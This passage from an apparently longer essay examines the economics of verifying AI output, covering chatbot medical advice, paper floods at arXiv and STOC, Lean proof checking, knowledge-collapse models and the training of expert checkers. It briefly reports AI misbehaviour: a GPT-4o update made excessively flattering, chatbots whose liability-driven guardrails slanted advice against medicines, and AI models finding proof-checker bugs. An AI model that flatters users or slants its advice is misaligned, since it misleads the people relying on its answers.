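Pricing can also affect how much work a provider puts into an answer. Vranceanu and colleagues cite an experiment in which paying physicians per service led to over-treatment and paying them per patient led to under-treatment. A flat monthly subscription resembles payment per patient, because extra computation costs the provider money and brings in no extra revenue. In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 with a router that sends some questions to a quick model and others to a slower, more expensive one. A provider that charges a flat subscription could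 save money by having such a router send the quick model questions that need the slower one, though this is not evidence that any provider does so. Providers often charge software developers by the amount of text, which rewards long answers instead.

There is better evidence that pursuing users' approval can distort answers. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. The company said it had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback. If users can't judge accuracy, their ratings will partly reward answers that are merely pleasant.

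Advertising is the closest match to a mechanic's commission. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports a test of 12 models on 33 physician-written cases. Adding a clearly labelled drug advertisement raised the share of responses that chose the advertised drug from 35 to 47.6 percent. This was a controlled test, so it doesn't show how often commercial chatbots mislead patients this way. Even a patient who saw the label, though, would not know what the model would have recommended without the advertisement.

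Over-treatment can also occur without payment. Cheng (2026), in *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs*, reports that across 200 cases, the tests and referrals models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as those physicians chose. Some of the extra tests may have been worthwhile. Still, a developer that fears blame for a missed illness has a reason to make its model recommend more tests, since it doesn't pay for them. Dulleck and colleagues similarly argue that liability encourages doctors to over-treat when diagnosis is uncertain and patients can sue over insufficient care.

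### Whether a second opinion helps

In the standard market, a customer who visits an expert has to accept the treatment, but a customer who can get a second opinion does not. Suppose two advisers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree 82 percent of the time, and when they agree they will be right almost 99 percent of the time. When they disagree, the user learns that one of them is wrong, but not which one. Agreement is weaker evidence if the advisers tend to make the same mistakes, as two chatbots may.

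A second adviser who won't carry out the treatment has less reason to exaggerate the need for it. Mimra, Rasch and Waibel found in a 2016 laboratory experiment that letting customers get a second opinion reduced over-treatment. A chatbot seems well suited to this role, since it is cheap and earns nothing from the treatment.

In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested something similar at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China, with more than 200 outpatient physicians and about 900 visits a day. When patients booked an appointment, the researchers randomly gave some of them access to a chatbot and encouraged them to use it before the visit. These patients received fewer prescriptions and more diagnostic tests. The changes were larger among physicians who were receptive to patients' input and among those who prescribed heavily. Patients with access to the chatbot also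 followed their doctors' advice less and were less satisfied.

A likely reason, based on the conversation logs, is that the chatbot routinely warned against medicines, especially antibiotics and traditional Chinese medicine, but recommended tests without such warnings. The researchers attribute this to guardrails that developers build in because of liability. Patients may have benefited from fewer antibiotics, but some of the extra tests may have been wasteful, so it is unclear whether patients were better off overall. The chatbot influenced what the doctors did, but its advice was slanted in a way that a patient would find hard to detect.

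The best doctors may avoid being seen to consult an AI. Erlei and Meub (2024), in *Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets*, let experts in an online experiment rent an algorithm that could raise their diagnostic accuracy to 90 percent. Without it, the weaker experts were right 50 percent of the time and the stronger ones 75 percent. When experts could build a reputation, the stronger ones were much less likely to rent the algorithm. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers traced this to experts who thought customers would see renting it as a sign of low ability.

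Information from other customers may help a customer more than their own research. Erlei cites a field experiment on repairs in which customers' ability to diagnose the problem did not improve outcomes, but online ratings did. Ratings based on users' impressions would miss the AI errors that users can't see. But because the same AI system answers millions of questions, testers can give it questions whose answers they already know and publish how often it gets them wrong. A patient could then know that a chatbot is wrong 2 percent of the time, but not whether a particular answer is wrong.

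## Why claims are cheaper to make than to refute

Testing a chatbot on questions with known answers is easy because somebody has already worked out the answers. When nobody has, checking a claim usually takes far more work than making it. The Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini wrote in 2013 that refuting bullshit takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it, an observation now known as Brandolini's law. It was a quip rather than a measurement, but the reasons behind it are easy to find.

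Suppose a company advertises that its medical chatbot is "as reliable as a doctor". A sceptic first has to decide what this means, because the company hasn't said which doctors, which patients or what counts as an error. Then the sceptic needs cases with known diagnoses, answers from both the chatbot and some doctors, and a write-up that others can follow. The result still has to reach the people who saw the advertisement, and the company won't pay to show it to them. It may also reply that it has since replaced the model.

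Checking a scientific paper involves similar work. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, points out that a reviewer has to find the central claims, locate the evidence for each, and work out the unstated assumptions. The author had much of this structure in mind, but prose leaves it out, so every reader has to rebuild it. Ma also argues that the effort of writing a plausible paper used to keep out a lot of careless work. AI has removed most of that effort without making checking much easier.

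The asymmetry doesn't hold for every claim. A sudoku may take half an hour to solve and a minute to check.

### Backlogs and the cost of a valid finding

Suppose a group of checkers can handle 100 claims a month. If 110 arrive each month, the backlog grows by ten a month and reaches 120 after a year. Delays start before arrivals reach 100, because claims don't arrive evenly. In the simplest textbook queue, where arrivals and checking times vary at random, about 9 claims are waiting or being checked on average if 90 arrive each month, and about 99 if 99 arrive.

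Most checkers eventually respond to a growing backlog by checking less carefully or turning claims away. Wikipedia's volunteers, for example, delete some AI-written pages without discussion. SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, stopped taking most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025, partly to ease the pressure on its moderators, according to its director, Cohen (2026).

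The backlog counts good and bad claims alike, but checkers are usually looking for the good ones. If the confirmation rate is p, a checker has to examine 1/p claims on average to find a valid one, so

cost per valid finding = time per check ÷ confirmation rate.

If each check takes two hours and half the claims are valid, reviewers spend four hours per valid finding. If only 5 percent are valid, they spend 40 hours. The software project curl stopped paying for bug reports after a flood of bad ones. If AI tools halved the time per check but the share of valid claims fell tenfold, reviewers would still spend five times as long per valid finding.

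An increase in claims can also bring more valid findings. Suppose each claim takes 2 hours to check. Checkers used to receive 100 claims a month, 50 of them valid, and AI adds another 400, of which 20 are valid. The average checking time per valid finding rises from 4 hours to about 14, but the extra 20 take 40 hours each. Forty hours is well worth spending on a proof of a famous conjecture, but far too long for a spelling correction.

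### When skipping the check pays

Catalini and colleagues build their model around two costs. The cost to automate a task, c_A, falls as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow. The cost to verify the result, c_H, falls much more slowly in their account, because it depends on human time and experience and on how long feedback takes to arrive. Together, the two costs define four kinds of work:

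| | People can afford to verify it | People cannot afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

The verifiable share, s_v, depends on how much of AI systems' work people can afford to verify. If c_A falls faster than c_H, more work enters the Runaway Risk Zone and s_v shrinks. The three economists note that the first popular AI products were chat, images and short pieces of code, which users can check in seconds. Output from agents that work alone on long tasks takes much longer to check.

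A company may have good reason to use such output unchecked. Suppose an AI agent earns a company 20 per task and gets 5 percent of tasks wrong. A check costs 10 and lets the company fix any error. An error that slips through costs the company 100 and other people 900. The company makes 10 per task if it checks and an average of 15 if it doesn't, because its own expected loss from errors is only 5. But other people lose an average of 45 per unchecked task, so the combined result is an average net loss of 30. If the company had to pay for the whole loss, its expected cost from errors would be 50 per unchecked task, and it would check. Catalini and colleagues recommend liability rules for this reason.

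Their prediction of a widening gap depends on the cost of verification staying close to the cost of human time. They expect human checkers to become scarcer, partly because automating junior work removes the jobs in which experts learn their skills. They also warn against using AI to check AI, because the two may share blind spots. Both concerns are reasonable when one language model reviews another's essay. These concerns matter less when an ordinary computer program can do the checking. Research publishing has recently produced good examples of both situations.

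### Too many papers

arXiv, the largest server for research papers that have not yet gone through peer review, relies on volunteer moderators. They screen submissions but don't verify the results. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gives arXiv's figures. It received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, so the first doubling took eight years and the second took two. The submissions of September 2026 also generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

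On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, a measure that Boboris describes as a stopgap. arXiv still received about 42,000 papers that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). This was about 4 percent more than in September, compared with the monthly growth of about 3 percent that would double submissions every two years. One month of data can't show whether the cap slowed growth, but the cap did not reverse it.

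The cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of a large collaboration can take turns, as the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) points out. It also doesn't stop thousands of new people from submitting one paper each. Avasthi (2026) objects to the principle of a cap because it ties the pace of science to the hours that volunteers can spare. Rejected papers count towards the cap, and it applies regardless of quality, even to a productive group with five sound results in a month.

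STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 papers in each of the two previous years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. Submissions had risen by 50 and 66 percent at two similar conferences and had tripled to 60,000 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. STOC's 99-member committee was also worried about authors who could generate a result with AI but not explain it. In response, it limited each author to five papers and ended anonymous submission, partly so that authors would stand behind their work. It also made submissions public, which lets reviewers use AI tools without breaching confidentiality.

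Authors must also supply a 20- to 30-minute video in which one of them explains the work. The STOC instructions don't require reviewers to watch it, but reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. The public list of STOC submissions still reached 1,665, which was more than the committee had expected and about 17 for each member. The list might have been longer without the rules.

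STOC's call for papers also required authors to post each paper on arXiv before the 2 November deadline. Some of arXiv's extra October papers may therefore have been posted to meet the rules of a conference that was trying to control its own submission numbers.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with results on 372 open mathematics problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted another 14 that needed repairs, which they consider normal for frontier mathematics.

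OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the computing used for an average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. At 40 hours per manuscript, one referee would need about 16 years to check the whole release. Some papers would take far longer, such as the 199-page one that rules out zeros of the Riemann zeta function from part of the region where they might lie.

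But OpenAI had done much of the sifting before outsiders saw anything, so they were not flooded with worthless claims. It had given the model about 4,000 problems and released results on fewer than one in ten. For many of those results, it also supplied a proof that a computer can check, which mathematicians seldom get from an author.

### How a computer checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. Each theorem has a precise statement and a proof, which Lean breaks down into very small steps. Each step has to follow by a fixed rule from a definition, an axiom or an earlier result. A small program called the kernel checks every step and rejects the proof if even one fails, whether a professor or a language model wrote the proof. The kernel requires the full argument, even where a human referee might accept "the other case is similar".

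Checking a formal proof by computer can take very little time. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that one kernel, con-leche, checks all 2.5 million lines of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in about 100 seconds. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Mathematicians who rushed to check it turned to con-leche, as Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche*.

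Kernels can have bugs too, and during 2026 AI models became very good at finding them. Lean's developers responded by including four extra kernels, so a false proof that exploits a bug in one is unlikely to get through all of them. Con-leche, which Claude wrote under Breitner's supervision, comes with a proof that its checking method can't accept a contradiction, assuming that standard set theory is consistent. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless asked to.

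Large proofs still need large computers to check them. When Anthropic produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician behind the Xena blog, to look at it. His computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. De Moura says the current way of checking with several kernels won't scale to the largest proposed projects.

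Until recently, writing the formal proof took the most effort. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) now gives instructions that any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can use to formally verify their own papers. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. In these areas, the effort needed for verification has fallen much further than Catalini and colleagues' model would suggest.

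### What still needs a human reader

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes its formal statement, but a person still has to judge whether that statement means what the author says it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A natural way to write this in Lean is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That slip does no harm, since nobody could prove the false statement. A formal statement that is true but weaker than the paper's claim is more dangerous, because the kernel will accept its proof.

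About 45 percent of OpenAI's manuscripts came with some Lean code, but none of the three it withdrew did. Xena found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle an algebra question that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code proved the main theorem in these cases, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" might well have assumed that it did.

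The human work depends on the length of the statement and its definitions, and hardly at all on the length of the proof. The formal statement of the 199-page result about the zeta function is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition, so an expert can read it quickly. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof filled thousands of journal pages. But the definitions behind that statement take up about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

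Mathlib makes this reading easier, because once experts have checked a definition there, anyone can use it in later statements without checking it again. The library thus illustrates verification capacity as a public good. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large effort to formalize more mathematics, but warn that a careless one would probably do lasting damage.

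Software proofs have the same limitation. One of the new proofs shows that test programs built from a certain library can't crash with a memory error if they run as a single thread and the input stays below a set size. The proof is useful, but it doesn't show that the library does what its users want.

Many important claims can't take this form. No kernel can confirm that a drug works or that AI has doubled the speed of a company's research, because the answer depends on facts about the world. Ma doubts that better AI will be enough for such claims, since people can keep flooding the system with output from worse models. Ma also argues that improvements in checking help less than improvements in generation, because somebody has to check each paper separately. This argument is weaker for machine-checkable claims, since one published proof file lets every reader repeat the check with little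 effort. In the volunteer's dilemma, if the effort of checking is a thousandth of what the result is worth to each person, the chance that nobody in a large group checks is only 0.1 percent.

### Four ways to restore the balance

Rate limits such as arXiv's are mainly useful for gaining time. They are simple to run and need no judgement of quality. They reduce submissions, but the confirmation rate improves only if people hold back their weakest work.

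Requiring a deposit makes people consider the quality of a claim before they submit it. Suppose a claimant gains G if checkers accept a claim and loses a deposit D if they reject it. A claimant who expects acceptance with probability p will submit only if pG is greater than (1 − p)D, or equivalently if p is greater than D/(G + D). With a gain of 100 and a deposit of 25, anyone who puts the chance of acceptance below 20 percent will not submit. Deposits work only if checkers reliably reject bad claims, and they discourage honest people who can't afford to lose the money.

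The threat of a ban puts researchers' future access at risk, much as a deposit puts money at risk. In May 2026, arXiv announced that it would ban researchers for a year if they submitted "AI slop" (Cole, 2026). But someone has to identify the slop first, and Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content "Welcome but Unenforceable"* (2026) reports doubts about whether arXiv's staff can do this at scale.

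A third approach is to make claimants do more of the work. STOC's video may take an author a day to prepare, while a reviewer can give up on it after five minutes. But the video tests whether the author understands the result, not whether it is true, and a correct theorem could fail because of a bad talk. Asking for a Lean proof is better where possible, since the extra work bears directly on whether the claim is true. STOC's *Experimental Program* for 2026 also let authors use an AI tool based on Google's Gemini to look for technical errors before they submitted.

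Ma proposes a new format for papers in fields that have no formal proofs. An author would publish a "blueprint" alongside the paper, a graph of its claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions, with links showing which items support or contradict others. If the blueprint takes the author ten hours to prepare and saves each reader one, ten readers are enough to make up the time. But because the time saved is the readers' and not the author's, a journal or conference would probably have to require it. An AI could also produce a neat blueprint for a bad argument, and although the reader would find the weak link sooner, they would still have to judge it.

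AI developers could adopt a simple version of this format without waiting for new software. A company that says its model poses little risk could name the version it tested, list the evidence for each part of the claim, and state before testing what result would prove the claim wrong. An outside evaluator could then start with the evidence instead of spending the first week working out what the company meant.

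## Who pays people to become expert checkers

Even when a claim is well organised, someone has to be able to spot its errors, and few people train for that purpose. A radiologist learns to recognise a misread scan by reading thousands of scans, and a lawyer learns to spot a dangerous clause by reviewing contracts. Clients pay for the scan or the contract, and the radiologist or lawyer learns to check other people's work as a by-product.

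If an AI system can give anyone a good reading of an ordinary scan, a hospital gains less from paying a radiologist to read it, and a student gains less from learning how. Other people also lose when a student decides not to train, because that student might have become a radiologist who noticed that the system fails on a new type of scanner and published a warning. Fetzer's *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop* argues that markets reward information tailored to one buyer and under-reward validation and replication.

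### The knowledge-collapse model

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model this worry mathematically. Each person in the model needs two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge, such as how a disease works, is useful to everybody. Context-specific knowledge, such as a patient's symptoms, concerns one case. A doctor who doesn't understand the disease gains nothing from knowing the symptoms, but understanding the disease may have some value even without them.

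Let X be the precision of the community's general knowledge and Y the precision of a person's knowledge of their own case. P(X) is the chance that an estimate with precision X is close enough to be useful. Someone who puts in effort e can expect a payoff of

U = g·P(X) + h·P(X)·P(Y) − eᵏ/k.

Here g is the value of general knowledge alone and h is the extra value of having both kinds. The last term is the burden of effort. Because k is greater than 1, each additional hour is more burdensome than the one before.

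The same effort produces two signals. A doctor who works through a hard case learns about the patient (the private signal) and adds a little to what medicine knows (the public signal). AI with accuracy A supplies only the private one. If s is what the person knows at the outset, and one unit of effort adds one unit of precision, then

Y = s + e + A.

People choose their effort, e, without considering how it affects the public signal, because one person's contribution to general knowledge is negligible. When AI is more accurate, their effort adds less, so they make less of it. Greater general knowledge increases their effort, because learning about a case is more useful to someone who can interpret it.

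Everyone's effort together determines what the next generation knows:

next X = 1 / [1/(X + N·e) + D].

N reflects how many people pool what they learn and how much each unit of effort contributes. D reflects how fast changes in the world make old knowledge obsolete. Suppose general knowledge, X, is 4, everyone's combined effort adds 4, and D is 0.125. The next generation starts with 1/(1/(4 + 4) + 0.125) = 4, so knowledge holds steady. If AI halves the contribution to 2, the next generation starts with 1/(1/(4 + 2) + 0.125), or about 3.4. With less general knowledge to apply, people gain less from studying their own cases, so they cut their effort again.

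Whether this decline stops depends on the elasticity of effort, which is roughly the percentage by which people cut their effort when the reward for it falls by 1 percent. The critical value is 4. Suppose people are making just enough effort to maintain a very small X, and X then falls to a quarter of its level. The reward for effort halves, and the effort needed to maintain X falls to a sixteenth. If the elasticity is 3, people cut their effort to an eighth, which is more than enough, so knowledge recovers. If it is 5, they cut it to a thirty-second, which is too little, so knowledge keeps falling toward zero.

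With an elasticity below 4, the community always settles at one positive level of knowledge, though more accurate AI lowers that level. Above 4, knowledge can settle at either a high level or zero, depending on whether it starts above or below a tipping point. Acemoglu and colleagues call the fall to zero knowledge collapse. More accurate AI raises the tipping point, and past a certain accuracy the high outcome disappears, so knowledge falls to zero from any starting level.

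More accurate advice helps each person directly, but it also reduces the general knowledge that everyone inherits. Further improvements help less once advice is already good, and they do more harm as general knowledge becomes scarce. Under a mild technical condition, long-run welfare therefore rises with accuracy up to some point and then falls, even when the elasticity is below 4. When collapse is possible and people pool their knowledge very well, the best level of accuracy is more than 80 percent of the level that makes collapse certain, which leaves a narrow margin for a regulator who can measure neither level.

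### What might prevent a collapse

Acemoglu and colleagues derive a two-phase policy. A regulator first suppresses AI recommendations entirely until people have rebuilt the stock of knowledge, then adds noise to cap their accuracy permanently at the best level. The first phase works only if enough knowledge survives to rebuild from. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, object that no developer wants to make its product worse and that a cap would need international agreement, though individual professions could restrict how their members use AI advice.

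They prefer the model's other remedy, pooling human knowledge better through means such as open repositories and professional networks. This always raises welfare in the model, but the returns diminish quickly. When N is already large, squaring it only about doubles the accuracy that a community can withstand.

Nobody has measured the elasticity that the collapse depends on. Estimates of how much people's working hours respond to pay are usually well below 1, so a value above 4 would be surprising, although people may give up studying more readily than paid work. Kallel and El Louadi expect the elasticity to vary widely, since liability, licensing and reputation give doctors and engineers reasons to keep learning. They suggest measuring it as AI assistants reach different workplaces at different times, and counting people who share less separately from those who stop sharing altogether. Activity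 on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, fell after ChatGPT appeared, but some of the same reasoning may have moved to private chats.

They also object that the model has only two fixed kinds of knowledge, which leaves no room for new kinds, such as knowing how to supervise an AI system. They add that its basic version assumes AI adds nothing to general knowledge, although AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure system, has clearly added to it.

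Acemoglu and colleagues partly answer this last objection with an extension for synthetic data, meaning data that AI generates without human effort. It adds a constant S to the public signal, which becomes X + N·e + S. Zero is then no longer a steady state, so some general knowledge always survives. More accurate personal advice still lowers the level of knowledge, while a larger S raises it. The extension varies A and S separately, so it doesn't show what happens when the same technical progress increases both. In mathematics, where a computer can check AI-written proofs, the increase in S may well have the larger effect. In a field where checking is slow, such as the long-term safety of a drug, S may be close to zero. Acemoglu and colleagues also let AI improve the pooling of human knowledge, and find that their main result holds unless this improvement is very fast.

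Robbins points out in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that everyone in the model is identical and lives for one period. Real communities include older experts whose main work is to maintain what others know, such as by editing a textbook or training a successor. They don't do this work for the private benefit that AI replaces, so they keep contributing when younger people stop. Adding them to the model would have much the same effect as adding S.

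### How juniors pay for their training

Somebody had to pay to train those older experts when they were juniors. The economist Gary Becker pointed out in the 1960s that an employer has little reason to teach skills that a worker can take to a rival. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* describes how law firms get around this. A firm can bill a first-year associate's contract reviews at $400 to $600 an hour, which covers the salary and the teaching, and the associate accepts less than the work is worth in exchange for learning. If software reviews the contracts, the associate has little work left to offer in exchange for training.

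AI can also make training more valuable. In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo compare the output of a fully trained person with that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. In their model, an apprenticeship is sure to be worthwhile if the ratio of the two outputs exceeds e, about 2.72, according to Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026). Suppose a novice lawyer produces 100,000 a year and a trained one, with AI's help, produces 300,000. The ratio is 3, so training is worthwhile. If AI improves until a novice has to produce 150,000 to beat it, and the trained lawyer's output stays the same, the ratio falls to 2 and training is no longer sure to be worthwhile. A firm can use the threshold to judge whether training is profitable, but it doesn't show whether society will get as many checkers as it needs.

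Rayo mentions two ways to fund training that no longer pays for itself. Graduates could accept lower pay for longer, or governments could offer grants and loans. Singapore already refunds up to 90 percent of wage costs when firms provide certified training. Competitors could also share the cost through an industry consortium, so each firm would lose less if a rival hired its trainee.

Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, estimates how much the lost training could reduce an economy's output. In his model, novices do routine tasks for experts and learn by watching them. A novice ends up as good as the best expert they worked with, or as good as their own best idea if that is better. Automating the routine tasks makes today's experts richer, but the next generation meets fewer of them. Automating 5 percent of entry-level tasks lowers long-run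 annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, and automating 30 percent lowers it by about 0.35. Compared with no automation, output in the 30 percent case is about 7 percent higher after ten years but almost 20 percent lower after a hundred. Ide stresses that this is an illustration, not a forecast. The model leaves out new junior jobs and new ideas from AI, and it assumes that AI only replaces novices. Tools that make novices more productive would raise growth.

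Catalini and colleagues apply the same idea to checking and call it the "missing junior loop". In plain terms, their equation is

change in experience = δ · studyᵞ · (practice + σ · simulation)¹⁻ᵞ − d · experience,

where δ is how productive learning is, γ is the weight of study relative to practice, σ is how realistic the simulation is, and d is the rate at which experience fades. Because the equation multiplies study by practice, no amount of study makes up for having no practice at all. If the two matter equally, cutting practice by 90 percent cuts the flow of new experience by about 68 percent. Good simulation can fill the gap, but the trainee then has to pay for practice that used to come with a salary.

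Catalini and colleagues also describe a "codifier's curse", in which an expert's corrections to an AI system can become training data that helps the system do without the expert. An expert who refuses to correct the system achieves little, because a competitor will sell the same knowledge. Long training therefore looks like a worse investment to students choosing a career.

### Whether scarce checkers will earn more

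The knowledge-collapse model leaves out wages, which should rise and attract new trainees if expert checkers become scarce. Catalini and colleagues themselves predict that income will shift towards people who can verify AI output and take responsibility for it. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that the effect on pay depends on which tasks a machine takes over. If it does the easy parts of a job, the work that remains is harder, fewer people can do it, and they earn more. This is the case for a lawyer who spends the day finding mistakes in contracts drafted by software. If the machine does the expert parts, less skilled people can enter and pay falls.

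Higher pay may come too late, though. Becoming a specialist can take more than ten years, and a student without savings can't live on future earnings in the meantime. As Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) points out, today's gains from AI come mainly from experts who trained before it existed, so a shortage might become obvious only when they retire. Pay also doesn't reflect a check's value to anyone but the client.

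Human checkers may also add less than their training suggests. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomized trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Doctors with access scored 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, while the model alone scored 92 percent. On those cases, the doctors would have done better to accept the model's answer. But the cases gave them neatly organized facts that a doctor in a clinic would first have to gather.

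### Colonoscopy and skill loss

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues. They looked at colonoscopies that doctors at Polish centres performed without AI, before and after the doctors began using it routinely for other patients. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of patients before and 22.4 percent after. Sánchez calls this a "signal", not a demonstrated effect, because something else, such as the mix of patients, may also have changed between the two periods.

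A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They counted the colonoscopies in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
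|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting gain and no loss in either group.

The two studies conflict less than it seems from their headlines. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by about 27 percent. For experienced Norwegian doctors, the results are compatible with a change in the odds of finding a polyp from a 24 percent fall to a 12 percent rise, so a smaller loss of skill is possible. Three of the inexperienced doctors also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase. Doctors who know the AI is gone for good may also concentrate harder than those who have it only on some days.

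Two smaller pieces of evidence are encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had learned with AI later performed better colonoscopies, but it covered only six doctors and used existing records. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls another group's findings a "reassuring signal". The evidence doesn't yet establish that AI erodes this skill. Colonoscopy is also mostly a matter of noticing things, so these studies provide little evidence about whether lawyers or scientists would lose the ability to follow an argument.

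### Entry-level jobs

Skill can also disappear when young people never get the jobs where they would have learned it. In August 2026 Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure.

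The Canadian result is a reason for caution about the other two, since a weak economy usually hurts new workers first. The French result is still worrying for training, because an employer has more reason to teach someone on a permanent contract. None of these studies measured what young workers learned. A firm might hire half as many juniors and train each one better, or hire as many as before and have them only approve AI output.

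### How professional colleges make expertise pay

Professional colleges are associations of practitioners that set training standards and run examinations. Some also license and discipline practitioners, a job that government boards do elsewhere. Henry VIII founded what became the Royal College of Physicians in 1518 and gave it the power to license doctors in and around London.

Licences address two of these problems. Patients who can't judge a doctor's skill can at least check for a licence. And because only licensed doctors may practise, students who pay for long training can expect to earn the money back. Exams also test general knowledge that a doctor with a good AI assistant might otherwise not bother to learn. Acemoglu and colleagues cite compulsory years of medical training as something that makes effort less responsive to incentives. According to the MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead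 to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), AI erodes collective knowledge in such professions without eliminating it.

Several groups share the cost of training. Trainees pay exam fees and accept low wages for years, and patients pay higher prices. In the United States, Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, also addresses Becker's problem directly by giving teaching hospitals more than $10 billion a year towards training new doctors.

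A doctor who passed every exam at thirty may have fallen behind by sixty. Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai reviewed 62 evaluations of doctors in 2005, and in about half, doctors with more years in practice did worse on every outcome measured. Many colleges and boards therefore require continuing education, and boards can suspend or withdraw a licence for serious failings. But attending a course is weak evidence of skill, and discipline usually starts with a complaint, so it can miss errors that patients don't notice.

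### Proficiency testing in medical laboratories

Medical laboratories have a stronger check, which doesn't depend on complaints. The College of American Pathologists, an association of doctors who specialise in laboratory diagnosis, has sent laboratories test samples since the late 1940s. A 1988 American law made such testing compulsory for most laboratories that do more than the simplest tests. Laboratories choose among several approved providers and pay the fees, which patients and insurers ultimately cover.

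For most tests the law covers, a laboratory receives five samples three times a year. The staff don't know the correct values. They must handle the samples as they would a patient's, and may not compare answers with another laboratory before the deadline. The college then compares each result with a target, often the average for laboratories using the same method. For blood glucose, a result normally has to be within 8 percent of the target, so if the target is 150, anything from 138 to 162 passes.

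A laboratory usually passes a round with four correct results out of five, but blood typing requires all five. A laboratory that fails twice in a row, or in two of three rounds, may have to stop offering the test. Suppose a good laboratory gets each sample right 90 percent of the time and a poor one 70 percent. The good laboratory has about a 2 percent chance of failing at least two of the year's three rounds, and the poor one about 46 percent. One round alone would separate them much less reliably, since the poor laboratory passes a little more than half the time.

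The staff don't know the correct values for the samples, but they know they are being tested and may take more care than usual. In 1985 Hansen, Caudill and Boone reported that American drug-testing laboratories performed much worse on samples disguised as ordinary patients' than on samples they knew to be tests. A laboratory can also cheat by sending a test sample to another laboratory, though it can lose its certificate if it does so deliberately.

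Most of this testing assesses equipment and procedures as much as people, but the cervical smear test assesses individuals. Each year, everyone who reads these slides has to examine ten of them in two hours and score at least 90 percent. A pathologist who calls a cancer normal fails automatically. After a third failure, a person has to stop reading slides until they complete 35 hours of further education and pass a longer test.

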